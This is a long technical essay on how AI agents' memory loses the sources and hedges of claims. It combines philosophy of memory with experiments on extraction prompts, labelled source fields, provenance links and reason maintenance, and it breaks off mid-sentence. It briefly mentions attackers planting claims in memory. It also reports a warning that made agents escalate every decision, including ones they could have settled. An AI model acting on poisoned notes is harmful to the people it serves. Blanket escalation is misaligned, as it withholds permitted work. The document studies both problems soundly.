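Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, rejects the idea that memory can only preserve. Fernández (2019), in *Memory as an epistemically generative source*, describes one of her cases, in which someone perceives a fact while attending to something else. For example, a driver deep in thought passes some roadworks and forms no belief about them. That evening a friend asks about the route, and the driver remembers the roadworks and only then comes to believe they were there.

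In another kind of case, the evidence against a belief later goes away. Someone believes a reliable friend who says that the mayor took bribes, while every newspaper reports that the accusation is false. The belief isn't justified, because the person ought to have taken the newspapers into account. The next day the newspapers retract their reports, and the belief becomes justified even though the person has only kept it in memory.

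Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, replies that preservationists can resist Lackey's counterexamples, for instance by saying that the friend's word supported the belief about the mayor all along and the newspapers only outweighed that support. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, accept that memory sometimes creates justification, but only under demanding conditions.

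Agents can produce both kinds of case. A model compacting a long history might notice for the first time that the conference fee in one message exceeds the budget in another. That note would be new and well supported, but the support would come from the two messages, not from storing the note. Evidence against a note can also go away. If the organisers' website gives 19 March and the organisers later correct it to 12 March, the agent has less reason to doubt its deadline note, but it can recognise this only if it recorded the conflict.

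Writing to memory can also add content without adding any reason to believe it, as when Mem0 supplied an approximate date for Alice's rumoured promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* defends human memory for past events, which also generates content, because this doesn't usually make it less accurate. This finding is about people, so it gives no reason to trust the details that an extraction model adds.

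### Keeping a belief until there is a reason to drop it

Harman's *Change in View* (1986), as summarised in a review by Feldman (1989), argues that people don't need to remember the reasons for their beliefs. A "foundations theory" requires people to keep track of their original reasons and abandon any belief that no longer has adequate ones. People can't remember most of their reasons, and trying to would clutter their minds, so the theory would require them to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman prefers a "coherence theory", in which people should drop a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad.

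By this standard, an agent may go on treating 12 March as the deadline until something counts against it. This is close to what agents did with flat notes in Kwon's tests, and it is risky because the memory write may have deleted the reason for doubt. A person who hears a date from a muddled colleague usually doesn't fully accept it, so they have no full belief to keep. But a memory write can make a half-accepted claim look fully accepted, and Harman's rule then allows the agent to keep a belief that neither it nor the user ever held.

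Feldman proposes a middle position, that people often acquire a new justification for a belief after losing the old one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him about this one. By contrast, he thinks he would not be justified in believing that it would be sunny for a picnic next Sunday if he had neither a forecast nor a similar record of being right.

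A flat deadline is more like the picnic case than the governor case, unless the agent has a good record with dates. The user's silence can also be evidence. To use invented figures, suppose the deadline has a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and the user would correct a wrong date half the times the agent mentioned it but would never object to a right one. After three mentions without a correction, the odds are 4 × 2³ = 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If the user has no way of noticing a mistake, the probability stays at 0.80. To count silence as evidence, the agent also needs a record of having mentioned the date, which a bare note doesn't provide.

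### Testimony from a former self

Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, compares remembering something with reading it in an old diary. A detective concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police his conclusion. The detective's reasons are still the clues, even if he isn't thinking about them. The chief doesn't know the clues, so the chief's reason is that the detective said so, which requires grounds for thinking the detective sincere and reliable.

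Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case. He finds his diary and reads that Plum did it. Barnett argues that he is now in the same position as the chief. A diary entry is testimony, but ordinary memory isn't, because it preserves the reasons along with the belief.

To see why, suppose someone reads two entries in their own diary, one they believed for good reasons and one for bad reasons. The reader has forgotten both and sees only the conclusions. If only the first were justified, the reader ought to believe it and withhold judgment on the second. But nothing the reader knows favours either entry, so treating them differently would be irrational. Barnett concludes that the entries are equally justified for this reader, even though the reader is to blame for the bad one.

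Barnett's argument conflicts with applying preservation to notes. Preservation gives "The invoice is unpaid" more warrant than "The deadline is 12 March", because a database is a better source than Dana's remark. On Barnett's argument, an agent that has only the two sentences can't reasonably trust one more than the other because of a source it doesn't know about. It could still use other clues, such as the fact that invoice records usually come from databases.

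The model rereads its whole input at every call, much as a person rereads a diary, but a full transcript still contains the reasons for what it records. An agent that can see the user's message is therefore more like the detective who remembers the clues, and compaction puts it in the chief's position.

The testimony view tells the agent to ask how reliable its earlier self was as a writer of notes. This has two parts: how often the writer recorded a claim correctly, and how often claims of that kind were true. Let *f* be the chance of a correct record, *r* the chance that the original claim was true, and *u* the chance that a garbled note happens to be true anyway. Then:

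probability that the note is true = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the probability that the claim is true is 0.74. A confident tone raises it only if the writer uses that tone more often for true claims than for false ones.

However, the writer of a note often hasn't judged whether the claim is true, so the agent shouldn't trust the note as it would a considered opinion. A detective who writes "It was Plum" has reached a conclusion, but a summarising model was instructed to record what will be useful, and it may not even be the model that reads the note. Its summary is more like the minutes of a meeting with the speakers' names left out.

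### Otto's notebook

A note might not count as testimony if it were part of the agent's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't thinking about.

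Barnett doubts this, but accepts that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, his entries should be treated like memories and not like testimony. Whether an agent's notes could qualify depends on what makes the notebook special. Clark and Chalmers list four features:

- Otto consults the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
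- He consciously endorsed the information at some point, and it is there because he did.

They considered the fourth open to argument, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

A compaction summary has the first three features. The agent receives it at every step and tends to accept flat statements. Extracted notes are less readily available because the agent sees only those a search returns.

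Whether a note has the fourth feature, past endorsement, depends on how it was written. If an agent checks the organisers' website and chooses to save the date, it has endorsed the note, as far as a language model can endorse anything. An automatically extracted note generally lacks this feature. One model picks a sentence out of the user's message, software saves it, and the agent may first see it weeks later, as if someone else had written in Otto's notebook. Compaction is a borderline case, because the same model may do the job and write the summary, but it can summarise a claim without accepting it.

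The endorsement condition seems more important for agents than for Otto. Without it, anything software wrote to memory could become the agent's belief, including a claim an attacker planted. But endorsement doesn't make a claim reasonable, because an agent can endorse a guess that looks like a finding only because it passed through a tool call.

Counting a note that doesn't record its source as part of the agent's mind wouldn't restore its warrant either. In Barnett's version of the story, Otto wrote down both the address and who told him, so his notebook can preserve his reason for believing it.

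### Does the clutter argument apply to agents?

Harman argued that limits on how much people can remember and retrieve restrict how well they can keep track of their reasons. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that this task is hard for people but not for computers. A program can record what each belief rests on. When it deletes a belief, it can follow the links to beliefs that depended on it and delete any that have no other support. Judging the coherence of a whole set of beliefs, which Harman's own theory requires, is probably much harder.

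The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors similarly objected that keeping track of sources is rarely worth the effort, because people seldom have to withdraw the original reason for a belief. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) responds that Gärdenfors didn't compare the effort the two approaches require, and that a system can record its reasons without having to use them in every revision. Gärdenfors's assumption also fits some agents badly, because the reasons for their beliefs change all the time, as when clients pay invoices or administrators change permissions.

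An agent has plenty of storage but limited space in the model's input. Harman's argument is therefore a good reason to keep most of the supporting detail out of the input, but not to delete it. In the earlier example of 200 notes, naming the sources added 1,400 words. If only three notes matter to a decision, the agent could instead read their original passages, which at 100 words each would add 300 words. But the notes must still contain enough information for the agent to know which ones to check and where to find the originals.

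Millgram also argues that "too hard" is a slippery excuse. If a student fails a mathematics exam, a sufficiently detailed model of the student's mind would show that the exam was too hard for that student, but this doesn't make the wrong answers rational. Similarly, an agent's limited input may explain why it acted on an unchecked date without making the action reasonable.

Millgram suggests that arguments from difficulty make more sense for someone designing a machine than for someone asking how to think. An agent's developer decides what the agent's memory keeps, whereas people have to work with the memories they have. Harman's defence of human forgetfulness therefore doesn't excuse a developer who discards sources that would have been easy to store.

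### Remembering a source to defend a claim

Mahr and Csibra (2018) argue in *Why Do We Remember?* that the ability to remember particular past events serves largely to support what people tell others about the past. Someone who remembers seeing an accident can claim more authority about it than someone who heard about it from a neighbour. Remembering how they know something also helps people decide when to insist on it and when to give way.

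On this account, an agent could use a note with no source for a long time without trouble, until somebody disagreed with it. If the user asks why it booked a flight for the wrong week, the agent can only answer that the date was in its notes. If the organisers then give a different date, the agent can't tell whether its own date came from their earlier letter or from something Dana said. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that models use sources to choose between conflicting claims but rarely as a reason to hold back. It also means that a developer who tests an agent only on undisputed claims will underestimate how much the agent loses when it forgets its sources.

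### Where the views give different advice

The views differ most when an agent is about to do something costly, such as book a non-refundable flight, and has only the deadline note, with no record of its source.

| View | What the agent should ask | What it should do about the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | How good was the original basis for the claim? | Find the original message, or ask the user |
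| Harman's conservatism | Is there a specific reason to doubt the note? | Book, if it knows of none |
| Testimony from a former self | How reliable are notes from this writer? | Book only if the estimated reliability is high enough |
| Mahr and Csibra's account | Could it defend the date if someone challenged it? | Find a source it can cite |

Preservation is the right standard for a developer who can compare each note with the transcript. It is less useful to the agent, which can't tell a well-founded note from a badly founded one. The agent can apply the testimony view, provided someone has measured how reliable its notes are. Harman's rule is reasonable for low-stakes, reversible actions, such as adding the date to a draft itinerary.

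Under all of these views, the loss of a hedge is no reason to trust a claim more, and new evidence can overturn a note, provided the agent can tell which notes the evidence bears on.

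## Writing the source into the note

Most prompts for writing to memory contain no instruction about sources, so the easiest fix is to add one that asks the model to record them. Developers can also add a warning to existing notes, give the source its own field, or have a program compare each note with the text it came from.

### Asking the model to keep the hedge

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon added an instruction to an ordinary extraction prompt to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of age, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". An access-control agent then used the notes from each version of the prompt to decide whether to grant requests.

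When the notes came from hearsay, the rate of wrong grants fell from 0.45 to 0.10 and the rate of escalation rose from 0.35 to 0.70, so the whole improvement came from escalating. A hedge can't do more than this, because the agent can learn from it that Alice's clearance is uncertain but not what her clearance is. All five hearsay claims were still saved to memory. When the user's statements were confident and authoritative, the notes stayed confident, so the prompt didn't simply make every note sound doubtful. With those notes, the agent made no wrong decisions and never escalated.

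Kwon's test was small, and the model still removed some hedges. Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test with seven models from 2026. They counted how often a model gave a claim from a tool or the assistant more authority in a note than its source allowed, such as by recording a web page's suggestion as the user's preference. When they told the models which claim to keep but nothing about sources, this happened in 55.8% of cases. When they also asked them to record the speaker, the degree of certainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, it happened in 9.9%. The models kept about the same share of the claims either way (83.5% and 82.5%).

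With prompts adapted from real memory products and a simple control prompt, the models kept only 26% of these claims and overstated about two-thirds of those they kept. One pairing of prompt and model had no overstated notes, but only because it dropped all 350 claims. Comparisons of memory systems therefore need to count dropped claims as well as misleading notes.

### Adding a warning afterwards

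A developer whose agent already has thousands of flat notes may prefer to add a warning when the agent reads them. Kwon tried two kinds. The first was a passive tag that described the stored value as recorded earlier and never verified. The second described the value as unreliable and instructed the agent not to trust it and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

Kwon tested both warnings on a memory that overstated someone's clearance and on a correct memory. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent wrongly granted access, and the last two show how often it escalated a request it could have decided.

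| Model | Wrong memory, no warning | Wrong memory, tag | Wrong memory, instruction | Correct memory, tag | Correct memory, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

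The tag made no difference to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen when the memory was wrong. It made the two Claude models much safer, but they also began escalating requests that a correct memory would have settled. The instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agent stopped deciding anything. This was almost inevitable, since Kwon had told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on the memory, and every decision did.

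Neither warning could help the agent tell a good note from a bad one, because Kwon attached the same words to both kinds. Like recalibration, a blanket warning lowers confidence in every note, including the invoice record as well as Dana's date. Zhan and colleagues found that a general warning that memory might be distorted cut unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 26.2%, but also cut actions the user had authorised from 49.4% to 26.1%.

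### Why agents read a tag and a hedge differently

Kwon's explanation is that an agent can separate a tag from the claim beside it. With "Alice's clearance is admin (unverified)", the agent can ignore the brackets and use the complete, confident statement before them, but "Alice is probably an admin" contains no such statement.

Two of Kwon's budget tests come close to directly comparing a caveat in the wording with one in a tag. In the framing experiment, describing the budget as a figure that nobody had ever reconciled nearly eliminated wrong approvals on all five models. In the tag test, Kwon put nearly the same remark in brackets after the figure, and GPT-4o-mini made wrong decisions at a rate of 0.66 with or without the tag. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

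A tag's effect also depends on the text beside it. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to notes that Mem0 had rewritten as facts, the five models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests. When the tag was beside the user's original message, four of the models wrongly granted 6% or less. The fifth, Qwen, granted 72% and seems to have ignored both the tag and the message.

But being separate from the claim can't be the whole reason that tags fail, because Zhan and colleagues found a kind of label that worked very well. They marked each note "Authorized", "Attested" or "Unendorsed", according to what its source allowed the agent to do with it. These are the averages for seven models:

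| What the agent read | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat note | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that mentioned its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Flat note with a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that mentioned its source, with a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Unlike Kwon's tag, these labels differed from note to note, and each stood for a rule about what the agent could do. The models were also newer than most of Kwon's, but GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when it read flat notes with labels.

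The researchers had assigned those labels themselves. In another test, a model identified the message that supported each note, and software turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the number of authorised actions barely changed (139 and 140).

However, the labels show permission, not truth. The benchmark's policy treats whatever the user states as authorised and whatever a tool returns as unendorsed. Dana's half-remembered date, which the user passed on, would probably get the highest label, and the database's record of the unpaid invoice would get the lowest. An agent that books flights needs to know whether the user wants the trip and whether the date is right, and these labels help only with the first.

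The sleeper effect led to the prediction that restoring a discounting cue would restore the discount, but the results support this only if the restored cue is specific. Kelman and Hovland reminded people who the speaker was, rather than warning them that speakers are sometimes wrong. In the original conversation, "I think" distinguished the deadline from the invoice, and putting the same tag on every note doesn't restore that distinction.

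### Giving the source its own field

A hedge kept in the first memory write can still be lost in the next compaction. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon describes a pilot in which a program looked for notes that had lost their hedges and a model repaired them. The model repaired eight of ten, usually by adding a phrase in brackets such as "(per informal report)". The next compaction deleted the bracketed phrases, and the final result for all ten notes was the same as it would have been without the repair.

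In a few of the repaired notes, the model happened to put the source on its own labelled line. Three of those four lines survived, compared with none of the four phrases in brackets. Eight notes prove nothing, but they gave Kwon the idea of a record with four fields: claim, source, certainty and date. The notes from the trip example might look like this, with invented dates:

```
CLAIM: The deadline is 12 March
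SOURCE: the user, who heard it from Dana
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS OF: 2 February

CLAIM: Visa processing takes ten working days
SOURCE: a web page of unknown authorship
CERTAINTY: unverified
AS OF: found on 3 February; page undated

CLAIM: The invoice is unpaid
SOURCE: the invoice database
CERTAINTY: asserted
AS OF: 3 February

CLAIM: There is time to get the visa before the deadline
SOURCE: the agent's inference from the deadline and visa records
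CERTAINTY: hedged
AS OF: 3 February
```

Kwon's format allows four values for certainty: asserted, hedged, rumor and unverified. The choice isn't always obvious. The page behind the visa record stated its figure without hedging, so a model could reasonably write "asserted". The record would then look as reliable as the one from the database to an agent that pays little attention to sources. A developer who uses this format should decide in advance whether the field describes how the source stated the claim or whether anyone has checked it.

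Wang and colleagues recommend storing more than this, including the type of source, the supporting evidence, which agent wrote the note, how it transformed the original, and a history of updates. Even the short record for the deadline has about 20 words, compared with 5 in the bare note.

### Sixty claims under tight limits

To test the format, Kwon wrote 60 claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine, news and scheduling. Each claim had two versions, which used the same words to give its source and certainty. One version put those words on labelled lines, and the other put them in brackets after the claim. One claim was that a patient was allergic to penicillin. Its source was the patient's adult son, and nobody had confirmed it against the records.

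A model then compressed each note together with seven others, which were the same for both versions, to a total of either 25 or 12 words. A model given only the compressed text judged whether the text presented the claim as established fact, qualified it, or left it out. Three attempts at each limit gave 360 trials per version.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
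| Standing survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims for which fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |
| Ties | 21 | 22 |

The fields improved results by about 15 percentage points on both models, but Haiku still lost the standing of most claims. It often dropped the claim altogether, which is safer than keeping it without its standing. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored the claim as bare fact in 28% of trials with brackets and 11% with fields.

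These limits are far tighter than in most real compaction, since 25 words for eight notes leaves about three words each. In an earlier run with ten claims, Kwon found only a small effect at looser limits. Even at the tight limits, those ten claims showed a difference of just 3.7 points, which could have been chance. Kwon wrote the other fifty claims after seeing this result, so the new ones may happen to suit the format.

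Kwon therefore wrote another 60 claims and, before running them, publicly predicted that the fields would improve results by 8 to 25 points. On Haiku, the only model in this replication, the fields improved results by 15.6 points, doing better on 38 claims and worse on one. This largely rules out that Kwon picked the original claims to fit the result, although Kwon wrote both sets.

In the main runs, each model judged its own compressed notes. Kwon labelled 50 of them by hand without knowing which format they came from, and agreed with the model on 43. The matched notes contained only a source and a certainty, so the experiment provides no evidence about the date field.

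### Labels help, but length doesn't

Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon wrote four more versions of each note to separate the effects of these differences. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of notes that kept their standing.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the source and certainty out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
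| Putting them in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence to the note | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models. Full sentences, such as "This came from Dana", made a large difference for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet. If Kwon had tested only one of the models, the results would have suggested a clear general rule that doesn't hold for the other.

Making the note longer helped neither model. The apparent harm to Sonnet may not be real, because Kwon measured a gain of 5.8 points when scoring the same notes with a word list instead of a model. Labels showed no benefit under the word-list scoring either, but this isn't strong evidence against them, because the list doesn't count "CERTAINTY: hedged" as a hedge.

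Full sentences did about as well overall as the labelled record, and Kwon couldn't detect a difference on either model. A developer could reasonably choose either, though a program can check labelled fields much more easily.

The experiment measured whether standing survived compression, not whether an agent then acted on it. This matters because Kwon's two papers seem to give opposite advice. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends putting the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, because agents ignore labels beside a confident claim, while *Explicit, Not Longer* recommends a label, because compaction deletes doubts that look like asides.

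The advice may conflict less than it appears to, because one paper is about the model that decides and the other is about the model that summarises. Software could store the four fields and, when the agent needs the note, turn them into a sentence such as "The user thinks the deadline is 12 March, from something Dana mentioned." Kwon didn't test this combination.

### When sources disagree

Labelled fields did worst with claims whose sources conflicted, which made up three of the six worst results across the two models. In one example, the sales team said that the Helsinki office managed a client, while the account plan named Berlin. Both sources had to go in a single field, so the model again had to compress a crowded phrase. Across the seven such claims, fields still helped Haiku somewhat but gave Sonnet essentially no advantage.

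Kwon suggests allowing more than one source per record but hasn't tested it. The agent could instead write two records, one with Dana's date of 12 March and one with the organisers' date of 19 March. Each date would keep its own source, but the agent would need to find both records. A fifth field identifying the conflicting record might solve this, but it would make the records longer.

### Languages that require a source

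Kwon compares the four-field record with languages whose grammar requires evidentials, markers that show how the speaker knows something. According to *Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023), more than a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials. Tariana, spoken in north-west Brazil, has five, which show whether the speaker saw something, sensed it in another way, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it by reasoning, or heard it from someone else. A Tariana speaker would have to choose one to state the conference deadline.

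In English, "Dana told me" is optional, so a summariser can delete it and still leave a complete sentence. In Tariana, a missing source marker is noticeable. Tariana speakers even add phrases such as "I saw" or "I have proof" when they speak Portuguese, which has no such rule. Software can impose a similar rule on an agent by rejecting any record with an empty source field, or by restricting the model's output to a format that requires a source.

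Evidentials also show why source and certainty need separate fields. Aikhenvald stresses that an evidential marks where information came from, not whether it is true, and that people can lie by choosing the wrong one. In Estonian, the marker for reported information suggests that the speaker won't vouch for it. In Shipibo-Konibo, the reported marker implies no doubt, and speakers express doubt in other ways.

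Evidentials usually identify a kind of source, not a particular person. Mamaindê, another language of Brazil, distinguishes second-hand reports from third-hand ones. The third-hand form would fit a date that Dana told the user and the user told the agent, but the agent still wouldn't know from the form whom to ask.

Speakers also have to decide how to classify new sources. In 1996, a Tariana man reported his first telephone call using the marker for things heard but not seen. By 2012, another man who used his mobile every day was marking calls as if he had seen the other person. Developers face a similar choice whenever they add a tool. For example, they have to decide whether a sub-agent's report counts as an observation or as hearsay.

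It is less clear that obligatory marking helps people remember sources. Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013), in *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, compared speakers of English with speakers of Turkish, which marks the source of information about past events. Turkish speakers remembered first-hand information and its source better than second-hand information, while English speakers did not. But when Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, used photographs instead of sentences, speakers of both languages tended to report seeing events that they had only inferred. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?* describes a similar lack of difference between children who speak English and children who speak Korean, which also marks sources.

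This matters less for agents, which reread the marker itself instead of having to remember it.

### Checking the note as the model writes it

Prompts and formats make a model more likely to record the source, and a program can check whether it did. The automatic checker that Kwon built for *FACTWASH* matches each sentence in a new note to the sentence in the original text that shares the most content words with it. It then checks whether the note has dropped a "not", a condition, a hedge, an attribution or a date. Two further checks look for conclusions and totals that have lost the figures behind them.

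For the bare deadline note, the program would match the note to the user's message, find "I think" in the message but no hedge in the note, and flag the note. It uses lists of words and phrases, so it doesn't need a language model.

Kwon tested how well the lists detected these words in biomedical, encyclopaedic and news text that other researchers had labelled. Precision is the share of the program's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

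| What the program looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attributions | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The program found almost every explicit negation but missed about half of the attributions. English has only a few common ways to say "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete. When Kwon searched half of the documents for missing terms, three new ones raised recall for negation from 0.88 to 0.94, and no others were worth adding. The same search raised recall for attribution only from 0.42 to 0.49, because people credit sources in too many ways to list. The program might catch "Dana mentioned it" and miss "that's the date going round Dana's office".

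A longer list doesn't solve this. Kwon wrote some unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to the list to catch them, which raised recall on those examples from 25% to 92%. On new examples of the same kind, recall was 14%, and three more rounds of additions brought it only to 29%.

A language model can catch some of the hedges and attributions that word lists miss, if its task is narrow enough. Kwon gave a small model one sentence at a time, asked whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and required the model to quote the words that showed this. On 200 sentences for each task, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 for attributions, with little change in precision. But when Kwon let the model flag real notes that the word lists had passed, all three of its extra flags were wrong, so in the released program the model can only cancel flags.

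On a set of 44 real notes, the word lists caught 95% of the bad ones, and 73% of their flags were correct. These figures are probably too high, because Kwon had used notes from that collection to adjust the program. On business email, where most lost attributions were harmless, only 34% of flags were correct. Kwon suggests sending flagged notes for review instead of blocking them automatically.

Labelled records make half of this job easier. The program still has to find the hedge in the user's message, but it no longer has to recognise one in the note. Kwon's version has three rules:

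- If the original contains a hedge, the certainty field can't be "asserted".
- If the original names a speaker, the source field can't be empty.
- If the original gives a date for the claim, the date field can't be empty.

The program doesn't check whether the name in the source field is correct. A record that wrongly named the organisers as the source of the deadline would pass the second rule, and it would mislead the agent more than a record with no source. Software could prevent some of these errors by filling in the role label and the date.

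## Keeping the original record and checking against it

A note that names its source and keeps its hedge can still leave out something the agent later needs. Suppose the user also mentioned that Dana was relying on an old email. The record "The deadline is 12 March; source: the user, who heard it from Dana" omits this, and a developer can't anticipate every such detail when choosing which fields to record. The developer can keep the note short and add a provenance link, a pointer to the original message or tool result. The agent then works from the note most of the time and follows the link when it needs the full wording.

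### Reading the original only when necessary

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a memory system called TierMem that works like this:

1. Software stores the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens. Each page has a permanent identifier, and nothing changes it afterwards.
2. When a page is full, a model writes short summaries of it, and the software attaches the page's identifier to each one.
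3. When a question arrives, the software fetches the most relevant summaries, and a small model called the router judges whether they are enough to answer it.
4. If they are enough, the agent answers from the summaries. If not, it reads the linked pages first and then, within a limit, searches the other pages.
5. The system can save what it found as a new summary, linked to the pages that support it.

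The main tests left out the last step. These are the results on the 1,540 questions of LoCoMo:

| What the agent reads | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s |
| Summaries, then original pages if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 s |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s |

Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54% fewer input tokens than reading the original pages every time. The reduction is 46% when the tokens the router reads are included. On LongMemEval, a similar benchmark, TierMem scored 75.2%, about midway between summaries alone (67.8%) and the original pages (80.8%).

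Most of the improvement came from having the original pages rather than from the links. Replacing the links with a keyword search of every page lowered accuracy on LoCoMo only from 85.1% to 83.6%. The links helped more on the questions that the router sent to the original pages, where they raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%.

TierMem's weak point is its router, which recognised only 72% of the questions that needed the original. It would probably do worse when a summary has lost a claim's standing, because the researchers trained it to accept summaries that produced a correct and complete answer, and a date with no hedge can meet that standard. TierMem is therefore better suited to recovering a missing book title than a missing "I think". An agent that books flights might do better with a fixed rule, such as following the link to the original before any costly action, however complete the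 note looks, but the study didn't test one.

### Links that stay correct as memory changes

One pointer per note isn't always enough. Zep (2026), describing its own product, gives three reasons: a model can combine several sources into one fact, the software can merge the entries for "J. Smith" and "John Smith", and new information can replace an old fact. Zep therefore keeps every source word for word and gives each fact a set of links to its sources. A merged entry keeps the links from both originals, and when a later message confirms or contradicts a fact, Zep links the fact to that message too. Kwon found that Zep can drop the attribution from the fact itself, so these links may be an agent's only way to find out who made a claim.

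When a fact links to several sources, Zep lets the developer decide how many of them must be trustworthy. In Zep's example, a patient's penicillin allergy appears in a hospital record, a lab report and a chat with the patient. One source is enough to block a prescription, because missing an allergy is dangerous. A note that the patient has consented to a procedure should count only if every source behind it is verified. Zep doesn't report how often its links are correct, and if one message was copied from another, links to both don't count as independent sources.

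*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) stores every item with its origin, its creation time and a pointer to the evidence. It also restricts the agent's answers with a rule called a citation lock. The agent may cite only items it opened while working on the question, and at least one cited item must support each claim. If the agent can't meet these conditions, it must decline to answer.

Zhu and Wu's argument that this makes fabrication structurally impossible seems too strong. Software can confirm that the agent opened an item, but a model still has to judge whether the item supports the claim. Their definition also lets the agent cite a stored note, so an agent could satisfy the rule by opening and citing the bare deadline note.

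Zhu and Wu's system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval with GPT-5.5, at about 3.5 cents and 16 seconds per question. With the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 92.2% at under a fifth of a cent per question. They never ran the system without its links or its citation lock, so the scores don't show how much either contributed. Not all of the ten other systems in their comparison have such links. Memobase, for example, deletes the original messages after processing them, so nobody can check its notes against them later.

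Wang and colleagues distinguish links to evidence that supports a conclusion from links to anything that influenced it, because a false note can cause an action without justifying it. An agent needs the supporting evidence to decide whether to believe a note, and the influences to find everything that a bad note has affected.

### Going back from a lesson to the run behind it

Agents also store lessons from their own past work. The record of a past run often shows only whether it succeeded, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which action made the difference. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved every time without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a stored lesson, most often a wrong one. One lesson stated that a task in a simulated home was complete once an object was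 beside a lit lamp, although the run it came from contradicted this.

Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a short explanation of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of the run. The agent starts with all the lessons. Its prompt tells it to open the original run when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. These are averages over eight sets of tasks:

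| What the agent has | Score | Failures on tasks it usually solves without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

(The agent without memory has a failure rate in the last column because it doesn't solve the same tasks every time.)

Most of the gain over having no memory came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points and made each task cost 1.17 times as much as with lessons alone. Some of those points may be due to the instruction to check. On the text-based game tasks, WikiTrace did better than lessons alone even when the agent never opened a past run, and the agent reported using fewer lessons.

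Opening past runs helped most when the agent had a problem to resolve. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when the agent opened a past run because an action had failed or it doubted a lesson, and by 3.7 points when it opened one without such a problem. The agent chose when to look, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. But the result suggests that agents should follow links when they have a specific reason to, rather than routinely.

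A past run is also better evidence for a lesson than a message is for a user's claim. The run shows what happened when the agent tried something, while the user's original message would show that the date came from Dana and that the user was unsure of it, but not whether it is right.

### Withdrawing a belief and everything that rests on it

A provenance link leads from a note back to its source. When the source turns out to be wrong, the agent also has to find everything that relied on it. Jon Doyle described a system that does this in 1979 and called it a "truth maintenance system", but Doyle (1983) calls "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name". The newer name is more accurate because such a system records the reasons for beliefs but can't determine whether the beliefs are true.

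de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, explains how these systems work. One program draws conclusions, and another records what each conclusion follows from and marks every statement as believed or not believed. The records run in both directions, so when a premise fails, the second program can withdraw whatever has no other support, as Millgram described. A withdrawn statement isn't necessarily false. The system just no longer has a reason to believe it.

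In the trip example, suppose the agent has booked a visa appointment for 20 February, and Dana then tells the user that the deadline is 5 March, not 12 March. If the agent has recorded its reasons, software can work out what this affects:

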